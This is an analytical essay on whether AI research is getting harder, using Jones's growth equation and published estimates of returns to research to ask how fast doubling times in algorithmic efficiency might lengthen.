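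Poor competition also cannot explain the results for chips. Bloom and colleagues measured how many transistors fit on a chip, not how much the chip added to the economy, and it still took 18 times as many researchers to keep density improving at the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency can likewise improve in a laboratory even if no customer ever uses the result.

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* objects more broadly that Bloom and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between ideas becoming harder to find, extra researchers getting in each other's way, and the economy making less use of new ideas. It compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine may be at fault, or the car may be going uphill.

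The last possibility mostly does not apply to chips, and crowding cannot easily explain the rest. If ideas were as easy to find as ever and the extra researchers merely duplicated existing work, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have added nothing to the pace of progress. Some duplication is likely, but total duplication would be surprising. The distinction matters for AI because it affects what happens once the number of researchers stops growing. Progress could continue at a constant percentage rate if crowding were the whole explanation, but it would slow if new ideas were also getting harder to find.

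Evidence from science gives some support to the view that important ideas have become harder to find. Clancy calculates that discoveries less than 20 years old received nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes before the 1970s but only about half more recently. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries and found no clear sign that they considered those made since the 1940s more important, even though science had expanded enormously. This evidence doesn't depend on how well markets work, but prizes are a crude measure of progress, and it can take decades for scientists to recognize a discovery's importance.

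### Institutions

Research might also have become less productive because of how people organize and fund it. Clancy mentions several such explanations. Arora and colleagues point to companies' retreat from basic science, and Cui, Wu and Evans to an aging scientific workforce. Bhattacharya and Packalen blame the growing use of citations to judge scientists, which can discourage them from trying unfamiliar ideas.

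These explanations are consistent with Bloom and colleagues' measurements but make them less useful as a precedent for AI. A decline caused by bad incentives could be reversed, and a field with better incentives might avoid it. The leading AI developers are young companies that do much of their own basic research, so problems at universities and older firms may not affect them much.

Chips are the hardest case for this view. Commercial competition gave semiconductor firms strong reasons to use their researchers well, and they could measure their progress against a target. Companies' retreat from basic science could still have hurt the industry, since the transistor came from a corporate laboratory, Bell Labs. But if institutional decline explains most of the 18-fold fall in research productivity, it must have been very severe in an industry that kept doubling transistor density every two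 years.

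## How does harder research turn into longer doubling times?

To forecast doubling times, economists have to weigh the growth of research input against the rising difficulty of research. Those who study AI progress mostly use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, when he was trying to fix Romer's theory of growth. Jones later co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

### From Romer to Jones

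Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, measured technology by the number of designs for new goods. In this model, the number of new designs each year is a constant times the amount of skilled labor in research times the number of existing designs. An engineer today invents faster than an equally educated engineer did a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on everything invented since then.

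Suppose 1,000 researchers add 10 designs a year to a stock of 100, which is 10% growth. When the stock reaches 200, the same researchers add 20 a year, which is still 10%. The doubling time stays at about seven years for as long as they keep working.

Romer acknowledged that this result came from assuming that researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the number of existing designs. If it rose less than proportionally, growth would slow. The theory could not settle whether research opportunities were running out. Romer chose the proportional version because it made the mathematics easier and because recent history gave no evidence that they were.

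The same assumption makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that data from industrialized countries contradict this. The US had more than five times as many scientists and engineers doing research as in the early 1950s, so its productivity should have been growing about five times as fast. Computer chips are a more extreme case. Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that an 18-fold increase in research should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. Density would then have doubled about every six weeks instead of every two years.

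### The equation

Jones kept Romer's basic structure but allowed research and existing technology to matter more or less than proportionally:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency as *A*. *R* is research input, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. Doubling the pace would then take four times as many researchers.

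The exponent φ, the fishing-out parameter, measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries give researchers better tools and more knowledge, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains in AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers can make each improvement only once.

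Doubling times depend on percentage growth, so it helps to divide both sides of the equation by *A*:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

This β is the difficulty parameter, not the steepness of METR's success curve. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate from the same research input falls by a factor of 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as long. The table shows examples.

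| φ | β | Yearly improvement after A doubles | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as large | 0.7 times as long |
| 1 | 0 | Twice as large | The same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | 1.4 times as long |
| 0 | 1 | The same | Twice as long |
| −2 | 3 | A quarter as large | 8 times as long |

If φ is above 1, past discoveries help so much that growth speeds up even with a fixed amount of research. With φ at 1.5 and a first doubling that takes one year, later doubling times shrink so quickly that *A* becomes infinite in under three and a half years. No real technology can become infinitely good, so φ could only be above 1 for a while. In Romer's model, φ is exactly 1, so growth neither speeds up nor slows down when the amount of research is fixed.

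When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, so the technology improves by a larger amount each year but by a smaller percentage. When φ is 0, a fixed amount of research produces the same improvement every year, as in Clancy's account of US corn yields.

When φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, so the same researchers add less each year, even in absolute terms.

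### How a doubling time can stay constant

For technology to grow at a constant rate, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If research input grows at a rate *n*, then R^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate *g*, then A^β grows at βg. The two cancel out when λn = βg, which means that

g = λn/β = r · n

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. The doubling time of technology is therefore

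doubling time = ln 2 / (r · n)

where ln 2 is about 0.69 and *n* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which research input grows in a year. Put more simply, the doubling time of the technology is the doubling time of research input divided by *r*.

Technology tends to return to this steady path. If it grows faster than r · n, difficulty rises faster than research can offset it, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, research more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

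The doubling time can therefore stay constant even when returns diminish steeply. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 3, the technology will double every year as long as research input grows eightfold every year.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth comes from research, which is part of the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow. For a whole economy, that ultimately depends on population growth.

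Growth can stay above its long-run rate for decades before that limit matters. In a rough calculation for the US, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950 to population growth, compared with 0.7 points to the rising share of people who do research and 0.5 to better education. The last two contributions can't continue forever, because the share of researchers can't exceed 100% and years of schooling are limited by lifespan. If only the contribution from population growth remained, income per person would double about every 200 years instead of every 35.

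AI research could be in a similar position. If its input is growing quickly because companies are moving people and chips from other uses, that growth will have to slow once few are left to move.

### When research input slows

The equation also shows how a slowdown would unfold. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve it by adding up research over time. If *A₀* is the starting level of technology, then

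A^β = A₀^β + βδ · (the sum of R^λ over the period)

In the simplest case, λ = β = 1, so *r* is also 1. Apart from its starting level, technology is then proportional to all the research done so far. To double it, researchers have to do as much work as everyone before them combined.

If research input triples every year, the cumulative total doubles every 7.6 months, however advanced the technology becomes. If input growth then suddenly drops to 20% a year, researchers still do more work than ever, but they take longer and longer to match all the work that came before. A year after the change, the doubling time is about 14 months. It keeps rising towards 3.8 years, where it levels off because technology is growing at a new steady rate.

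If research input stops growing, the doubling time increases without limit. The first doubling after the change takes 11 months, the second 22 and the third 44.

How quickly doubling times lengthen depends on β as well as *r*. If λ and β are both 0.5, *r* is still 1, so the technology doubles every 7.6 months while research input triples each year. But when growth in research input slows, the doubling time rises more gently. The table shows the doubling time, in months, implied by the growth rate at each moment.

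| Years after the change | Input grows 20% a year, λ = β = 1 | Input grows 20% a year, λ = β = 0.5 | Input stops growing, λ = β = 1 | Input stops growing, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 27 | 19 | 41 | 24 |
| 8 | 37 | 27 | 74 | 41 |
| Eventually | 46 | 46 | No limit | No limit |

With the lower values, each stage of the slowdown takes twice as long to arrive. When input stops growing, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, instead of twice as long. Four more doublings would take about five and a half years, compared with nearly fourteen when λ and β are both 1, and two and a half at the old pace.

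On their steady paths, both technologies doubled every 7.6 months while research input tripled every year, so a forecaster could work out *r* from those figures but not β. If research input settles at a slower growth rate, *r* is enough to predict the eventual doubling time, but not how soon the technology will reach it. If research input might stop growing, the forecaster needs to know β.

If research input stays fixed, the equation implies that the doubling time lengthens each year by about 8.3 months multiplied by β, however fast the technology was growing at first. A doubling time of 7.6 months today will become about 16 months after a year if β is 1, or about 9 months if β is 0.2.

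Jones finds that an economy whose productivity growth is falling from 2% a year towards 1% gets halfway there in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. AI would probably adjust much sooner than an economy with the same β, because a fast-growing technology uses up its easy discoveries faster. In the example above with λ = β = 1 and input growth cut to 20% a year, the growth rate gets halfway to its new level in ten months. If AI resembles that example, a sharp slowdown in the growth of research input should noticeably lengthen the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency within a year or two.

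### Chips and the whole economy

On a steady path, *r* is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over those 43 years, or about 7% a year. The ratio gives an *r* of about 5, so each doubling of research input came with about five doublings of density. This *r* implies a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1.

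Chip density rose roughly three million-fold while research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold. Returns to research were therefore high even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

For the whole economy, β is about 3. If λ is 1, φ is then about −2 and *r* is about a third. A 3.4-fold rise in productivity would then produce the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Jones gives a higher β for corn and soybeans, around 6 or 7.

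These differences would matter a lot if research input grew slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5% a year. At 5%, a technology with the *r* of chips would double every 2.8 years. With an *r* of 1, it would double every 14 years, and with the economy's *r* of one third, it would double every 43 years. Research input in AI has grown much faster than 5% a year, and could continue to if AI systems do more of the research.

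The comparison is not entirely fair, because *r* depends on how one measures the technology. Chip density quadruples when engineers halve the width of each transistor and the space around it. If Bloom and colleagues had measured progress by how often that width halved, they would have counted half as many doublings from the same research, and *r* would have been 2.5 instead of 5.

Erdil and colleagues consider the equation suitable for a measure if exponential growth in research input should eventually make that measure grow exponentially. By this rule, time horizon is a better choice than the ECI, whose scores rise by a roughly steady number of points each year. But *r* can differ even among suitable measures, so an estimate for algorithmic efficiency can't simply be applied to time horizon. If time horizon doubled twice for every doubling of algorithmic efficiency, its *r* would be twice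 as high.

### Problems in applying the model

Dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research inputs gives a reliable estimate of *r* only when both rates have been steady for a while. In the example where λ and β are both 1, the true *r* is 1. Just after inputs go from tripling each year to growing 20% a year, the technology is still growing at its old pace, so the estimate is 6. Just after the opposite change, it would be 0.17. AI companies have changed how fast they add staff and compute, so estimates that cover only a year or two of AI research could be much too high or much too low.

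More detailed data can in principle separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues show that this takes at least four measurements of the level of technology, or more if the data are noisy, along with a record of research input between them. In practice, they often cannot show that any measure of research input predicts progress better than a model that leaves research out. Research may still drive progress, but inputs and technology have often both risen so smoothly that we can't tell from the data how one responds to the other.

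It can also be unclear what to count as research input. For a chess program, one could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually starts very small and grows much faster than the wider one, so counting only that group makes *r* look lower. The same problem arises in AI, where a count of researchers at the leading companies would grow at a different rate from one that included universities.

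Surveys of earlier estimates give some support to the gentler version of the slowdown. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira, which found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows (a low β) but quite strongly as more researchers work at the same time (a λ well below 1). These studies mostly concern whole economies and often measure ideas by counting patents, so they are weak evidence about AI.

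Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI that the equation's biggest weakness is that it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Under the equation, as long as λ is above 0, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality the pace must have a limit, because people can divide a project only so far. Trammell is surely right about extreme cases, and AI could be one of them, since companies can run vast numbers of copies of the same system.

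A λ estimated from human research teams could instead be too pessimistic. Human researchers duplicate some effort because they communicate slowly and only partly understand each other's work. Trammell suggests that larger AI systems might avoid this duplication by doing the work of several people within a single mind.

Tadepalli objects to treating research input as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. The objection is a serious problem for any forecast that counts many copies of a weak AI system as equivalent to a few excellent researchers. It matters less for the past, when AI companies' growing staff had broadly similar skills.

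The equation also assumes that β never changes. Trammell once thought that β had risen over human history. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the past million years suggested that before modern times, doubling the population roughly doubled productivity's growth rate. That implies a β of about 0, compared with about 3 for the last century. If the rise continued, ideas would get harder to find at an accelerating rate, and doubling times would lengthen faster than the equation predicts.

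Trammell now doubts this interpretation because the two figures measure different things. Before modern times, better technology mostly supported a larger population, whereas modern growth consists largely of new and better goods for each person. Even so, this history is no reason to think β is constant. In AI, a new approach such as reasoning models could make new, easy discoveries possible and lower β for a few years. An estimate of β from those years would understate the next slowdown.

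## How steeply do returns fall in AI software research?

Published estimates of the returns to research (*r*) in AI and other software range from about 0.8 to 4, and most are between 1 and 2. At an *r* of 1, algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. AI research therefore seems to get harder as it advances, but far less steeply than research in the economy as a whole, where *r* is about a third. The evidence is thin because most estimates reuse the same few measurements. Reasonable changes to the data can also move *r* from well below 1 to above 3.

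### Two growth rates

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research input. If efficiency and input both triple every year, *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency grows tenfold while input triples, *r* is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* if input doubles yearly | *r* if input triples yearly | *r* if input quadruples yearly |
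|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Existing data do not much narrow down how steeply returns fall. Tadepalli points out that published figures for efficiency growth differ by up to a factor of ten, and the growth of research input depends on whether one counts people, computing power or both. The lowest value in the table is slightly below the *r* of the whole economy, and the highest is ten times as large.

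### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues tracked its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from 2013 to 2024. Faster hardware raises a program's rating by a predictable amount, so they could express each improvement in the program as an equivalent gain in speed. A rise of about 100 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network where developers try out proposed changes.

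Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily records of testing, so they did not have to assume a steady path. They fitted Jones's full equation, adding random variation and occasional jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it started using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit gave an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. The difficulty parameter β was 0.48 and the duplication parameter λ was 0.39.

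Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% a year gives an *r* of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The two differ because Stockfish was improving faster than it could sustain. At an *r* of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The doubling time should therefore lengthen from about 15 months to more than three and a half years, even if testing keeps growing at the same rate. If AI is in a similar position, dividing the growth rates would overstate *r* and hide a coming slowdown.

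The chess data may also be biased, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Good ideas would then increase both research effort and progress. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this, and it could push their estimate in either direction. They did find a statistically significant link between research input and progress in the chess data, which they did not find in their analysis of the US economy. In the US data, researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three would.

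### Other software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period. They measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The table includes the growth in authors that their figures imply.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Implied growth in authors per year | Median *r* (90% interval) |
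|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

The reinforcement-learning figure measures efficiency in using training data, not compute. The solvers in the third row, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, have the highest *r* even though they improved much more slowly than AI. The number of people working on them also grew slowly, so each doubling of research came with several doublings of efficiency.

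These intervals rest on one data point per field. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range for *r*, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, then updated it using the field's average rate of progress. The results stayed fairly close to the simple ratios of growth rates, and the chess example shows how misleading those ratios can be. One data point is also too little to test whether the equation suits the field.

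The value of β, which determines how quickly doubling times would lengthen if research input stopped growing, is also very uncertain. For computer vision, its 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 4. Each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before at the low end of that range, and about 17 times as long at the high end.

Later work has nonetheless relied heavily on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes them as an *r* of 1.25 and uses that as its default for AI software, though it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β.

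### Estimates adjusted by judgment

Eth and Davidson started from the same results and added a broad comparison. Across many families of algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They estimated an *r* of about 4 from these rates but warned readers not to put much weight on it.

The warning is justified, because the families differ widely around the median. Nearly half hardly improved at all, which would make their *r* close to zero. About a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency, so the same 7% growth in input would give them an *r* above 10.

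Eth and Davidson then raised their estimates to allow for gains that measures of training efficiency miss. Counting later improvements that combine with better training methods, such as fine-tuning a model or making it run faster, might double *r*. Counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the compute available for research stopped growing.

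In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started with the computer vision estimate and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows developers to build more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
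| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Some steps are based on evidence. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate from 3 to 1.7 after comparing two studies of image recognition. One measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, whereas the study behind the starting figure found nine. Other steps are closer to guesses. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* after small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would have reduced the final estimate to 1.0, and using 2.5 would have raised it to 1.5.

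They divided and multiplied their final estimate of *r*, 1.2, by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but a commenter on the LessWrong version still worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. That worry is reasonable, since the estimate is only as reliable as the least certain step in the calculation.

The 1.2 also differs from most other estimates because it measures the return to researchers' thinking alone, with experimental compute held fixed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, thinking and compute contribute equally to research. If both grew together, their central assumptions (λ of 0.6 and β of 0.25) would imply an *r* of 2.4.

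### Language models

In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* separately for language models. They counted papers that OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning, and used the same statistical method as Erdil and colleagues. Their estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision they estimated 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), slightly lower than the earlier estimate for that field.

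Papers are a poor measure of the work done inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's staff and compute after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. They combined the two by giving compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. A fuller accounting raised it to about 75%.

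With that weighting, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The training efficiency of language models tripled every year, so *r* is about 0.96. Any share between 59% and 75% gives an *r* between 0.93 and 0.99, so the exact weight matters little. The choice of what to count as research matters much more. Staff alone would give an *r* of 1.3 and compute alone would give 0.85, while papers gave 1.89.

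### How fast has research input grown?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth rates differ widely between companies, and estimates for the same company vary by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, puts yearly staff growth at 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. With Epoch AI's headcounts, the post's figures are 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic.

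These differences matter because analysts usually pair one company's staff growth with an efficiency trend for the whole industry. If efficiency triples every year, Google DeepMind's staff growth implies an *r* of 3.3, and Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic implies 1.0. The industry-wide trend cannot show whether Google DeepMind's researchers are that much more productive, because applying it to each company means assuming that they all improve at the same pace.

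The fastest growth also started from a small base. The Information reported that early in the hiring boom, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in a year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Many of the new employees had presumably been doing AI research elsewhere, so not all of this growth was new research effort.

Headcount has also become a worse measure of research effort as AI companies have expanded their sales teams. According to Epoch AI, the share of job openings in sales and related work rose in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees to its push to sell more to businesses. If a company doubles its staff while the share doing research falls from 50% to 40%, its research staff grows only 1.6-fold, and an estimate of *r* based on total headcount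 would be about a third too low.

Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, and that Google may not count people in equivalent jobs as AI staff.

Experimental compute is even harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's total compute spending, which also pays for large training runs and serving customers. If spending on experiments grew at a different rate, their estimate of input growth is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues recommend that laboratories publish their spending on experimental compute, broken down by type of research.

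Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that runs AI systems doing research as a research input. Most published estimates of *r* leave this out. As AI takes on more of the work, research input will grow faster than staff and experiments alone, so these estimates will be too high. The error is probably small for estimates based on the computer vision data, most of which predate useful AI research assistants, but it could be large for estimates that use 2026 data.

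### Which way could the estimates be wrong?

Ideas that spread between fields make *r* hard to estimate. For example, language models depend on residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a neural network), which came largely from computer vision. A count of language-model papers or OpenAI's staff misses that contribution. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise *r*, because researchers and compute at universities have grown more slowly than at AI companies. But they point out that outside ideas may contribute less than they seem to, since a method developed at a university may not work at the scale of a leading AI model.

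Existing estimates of *r* could be too high because compute has grown rapidly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that these estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on larger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large improvements in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so someone who discovered it without access to big computers would have seen much smaller gains.

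This problem would matter most if compute stopped growing while the supply of researchers, human or AI, kept increasing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that under a simple model, the effective return would then fall by two-thirds, reducing even their highest estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. Eth and Davidson only halved theirs, because they expect researchers to find ways around the shortage, such as running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which gives some support to that expectation but does not show that small experiments are enough to discover better methods.

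Assuming a steady path could bias the estimate of *r* in either direction. AI companies may have the opposite problem from Stockfish, because their research input grew very quickly after ChatGPT and its full effect on efficiency may take time to appear. In that case, the estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's data is too low. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency has improved at a constant rate, but they think the evidence for this is weak, partly because reasoning models may have sped up the improvement.

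Training efficiency might also be the wrong measure. AI companies benefit when their models need less compute to run, too, and research may improve training and running efficiency at different rates. Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence itself, if it could be measured, might have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower *r*. Eth and Davidson instead raise *r* to account for new capabilities. Neither view is clearly right, because there is no agreed scale for capability.

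Some of the separate estimates of λ and β are also implausible. The median λ for computer vision is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values in earlier estimates unrealistic, though they hope the ratio of λ to β is still roughly correct. Even if it is, the implausible values are a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on β as well as *r*.

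### What a value near 1 would mean

If *r* and λ are both 1 in AI software, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. In the whole economy, each doubling takes about eight times as much, and in computer chips only 14% more. AI software appears to lie between the two, probably closer to chips, though a different way of measuring efficiency could change the comparison.

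The evidence that returns diminish is stronger than the evidence for any exact value. In chess, Erdil and colleagues did not assume that β was positive, and their estimate was seven standard errors above zero. The single-data-point estimates are not evidence of diminishing returns, because their method assumes a positive β. For AI itself, the main evidence resembles Jones's evidence against Romer. Research input has grown several-fold a year without a comparable rise in the growth rate of efficiency, and duplicated work alone probably cannot explain this.

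An *r* near 1 supports the premise that AI research gets harder, but doubling times would lengthen substantially only if research input grew more slowly. Whether *r* is above or below 1 also matters for whether AI systems that do research could produce self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli estimates *r* at 1.07, but the 95% interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, is far too wide to establish which side of 1 it falls on.

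### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. This would directly test whether people can make progress without more computing power. Current estimates rely mostly on assumptions about this.

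They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute would hold back research less. A third set of experiments would vary training data and algorithms separately to find out how much of the measured progress comes from better data. Studies of published papers cannot separate the two properly, because the researchers do not control which algorithms and data each developer used.

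Only a few organizations could afford the large-scale tests. As a cheaper alternative, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether most improvements come from the laboratories with the most compute, or from the same small group of researchers.

To measure β, researchers need to track how much work each further gain takes as the technology advances. A trial of compute budgets would show only how much compute matters at one moment. Because efficiency doubles in well under a year, a few years of regular efficiency measurements could be enough, provided they came from the same company as the records of staff and experiments.

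## Do AI publications show the field running short of ideas?

AI publications show researchers crowding into fewer topics, but they are weak evidence that the field is running short of ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It argues that each AI breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas and then a decline, and that each decline was steeper than the last. It attributes this to researchers' tendency to converge on whichever approach is winning, a tendency the usual growth models leave out.

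### A narrower field

Lu and colleagues measured how concentrated research attention is by picking out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, counting how many papers shared each keyword, and calculating a Gini coefficient for every year. The coefficient would be 0 if every keyword appeared in equally many papers, and close to 1 if a few keywords accounted for nearly everything. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, even after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the current era of neural networks in 2012. In the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017, the coefficient rose to 0.33, while AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

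Researchers also moved into AI from other fields. Lu and colleagues labeled each author by the area in which they published most that year (AI, systems or theory) and found 918,862 changes of label, 53.81% of them into AI. At most the other 46.19% were moves out of AI, so AI gained at least 70,000 more people than it lost. AI had a net gain in every year of the data, so this migration began long before attention narrowed. Some of these authors may not have changed their interests much, since the AI category is broad enough to include QR codes and some kinds of image encryption. By Lu and colleagues' own definition of age, the probability of moving into AI peaked about 32 years after a researcher's first publication, although they call the typical migrant mid-career.

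Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, perhaps because many of them are new to AI. Part of the fall could also come from the changing mix of conferences, since only one of those listed, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has reviews dated before 2021.

An independent study confirms the narrowing but not its timing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers from each year. Computer-science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The trend in computer science slowed slightly after 2021. If bigger breakthroughs capture more attention, as Lu and colleagues claim, the trend should have sped up once large language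 models became popular.

### Births and deaths of ideas

Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as new in the first year it is stable and as dead after three consecutive years in which it is not, though it can return later.

The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then fell back each time. AI had more new ideas and fewer dead ones than the rest of computer science, so these results do not suggest that AI is unusually short of ideas.

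The claim about exhaustion is based on the number of active ideas, meaning all the nouns that have ever been stable minus those currently dead. Lu and colleagues fitted separate S-shaped curves to this number for the periods before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017.

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

Here *n₀* is the number of ideas inherited from the previous period, *K* is how many more the new approach can support, *s* is how quickly they appear, and *t₀* is the year of fastest growth. The curve levels off at n₀ + K, the carrying capacity, ecologists' term for the largest population an environment can sustain. In each period the actual number of ideas eventually dropped below the curve, and Lu and colleagues modeled the shortfall as an exponential decline. With a decline rate of 0.05 a year, for example, the number would be 14% below the curve after three years.

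Lu and colleagues found that each breakthrough raised the carrying capacity. The later shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. With large language models, the number of active ideas began to fall before it reached a new ceiling. They caution that the period after 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models.

Even the earlier part of the pattern is weakly supported. The curve and its decline have six adjustable numbers, and the middle period has at most six yearly data points, so a close fit would be unsurprising even if the model were wrong. The claim that bigger breakthroughs lead to steeper exhaustion also rests on only two breakthroughs and an unfinished third.

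The downturn in recent years could partly reflect missing data. A noun counts as stable in 2025 only if it appears in ten papers in 2026, but the data end in December 2025, so no noun can pass the test for that year. Some nouns would also fail the test for 2024 if the database had not yet added all the papers from 2025.

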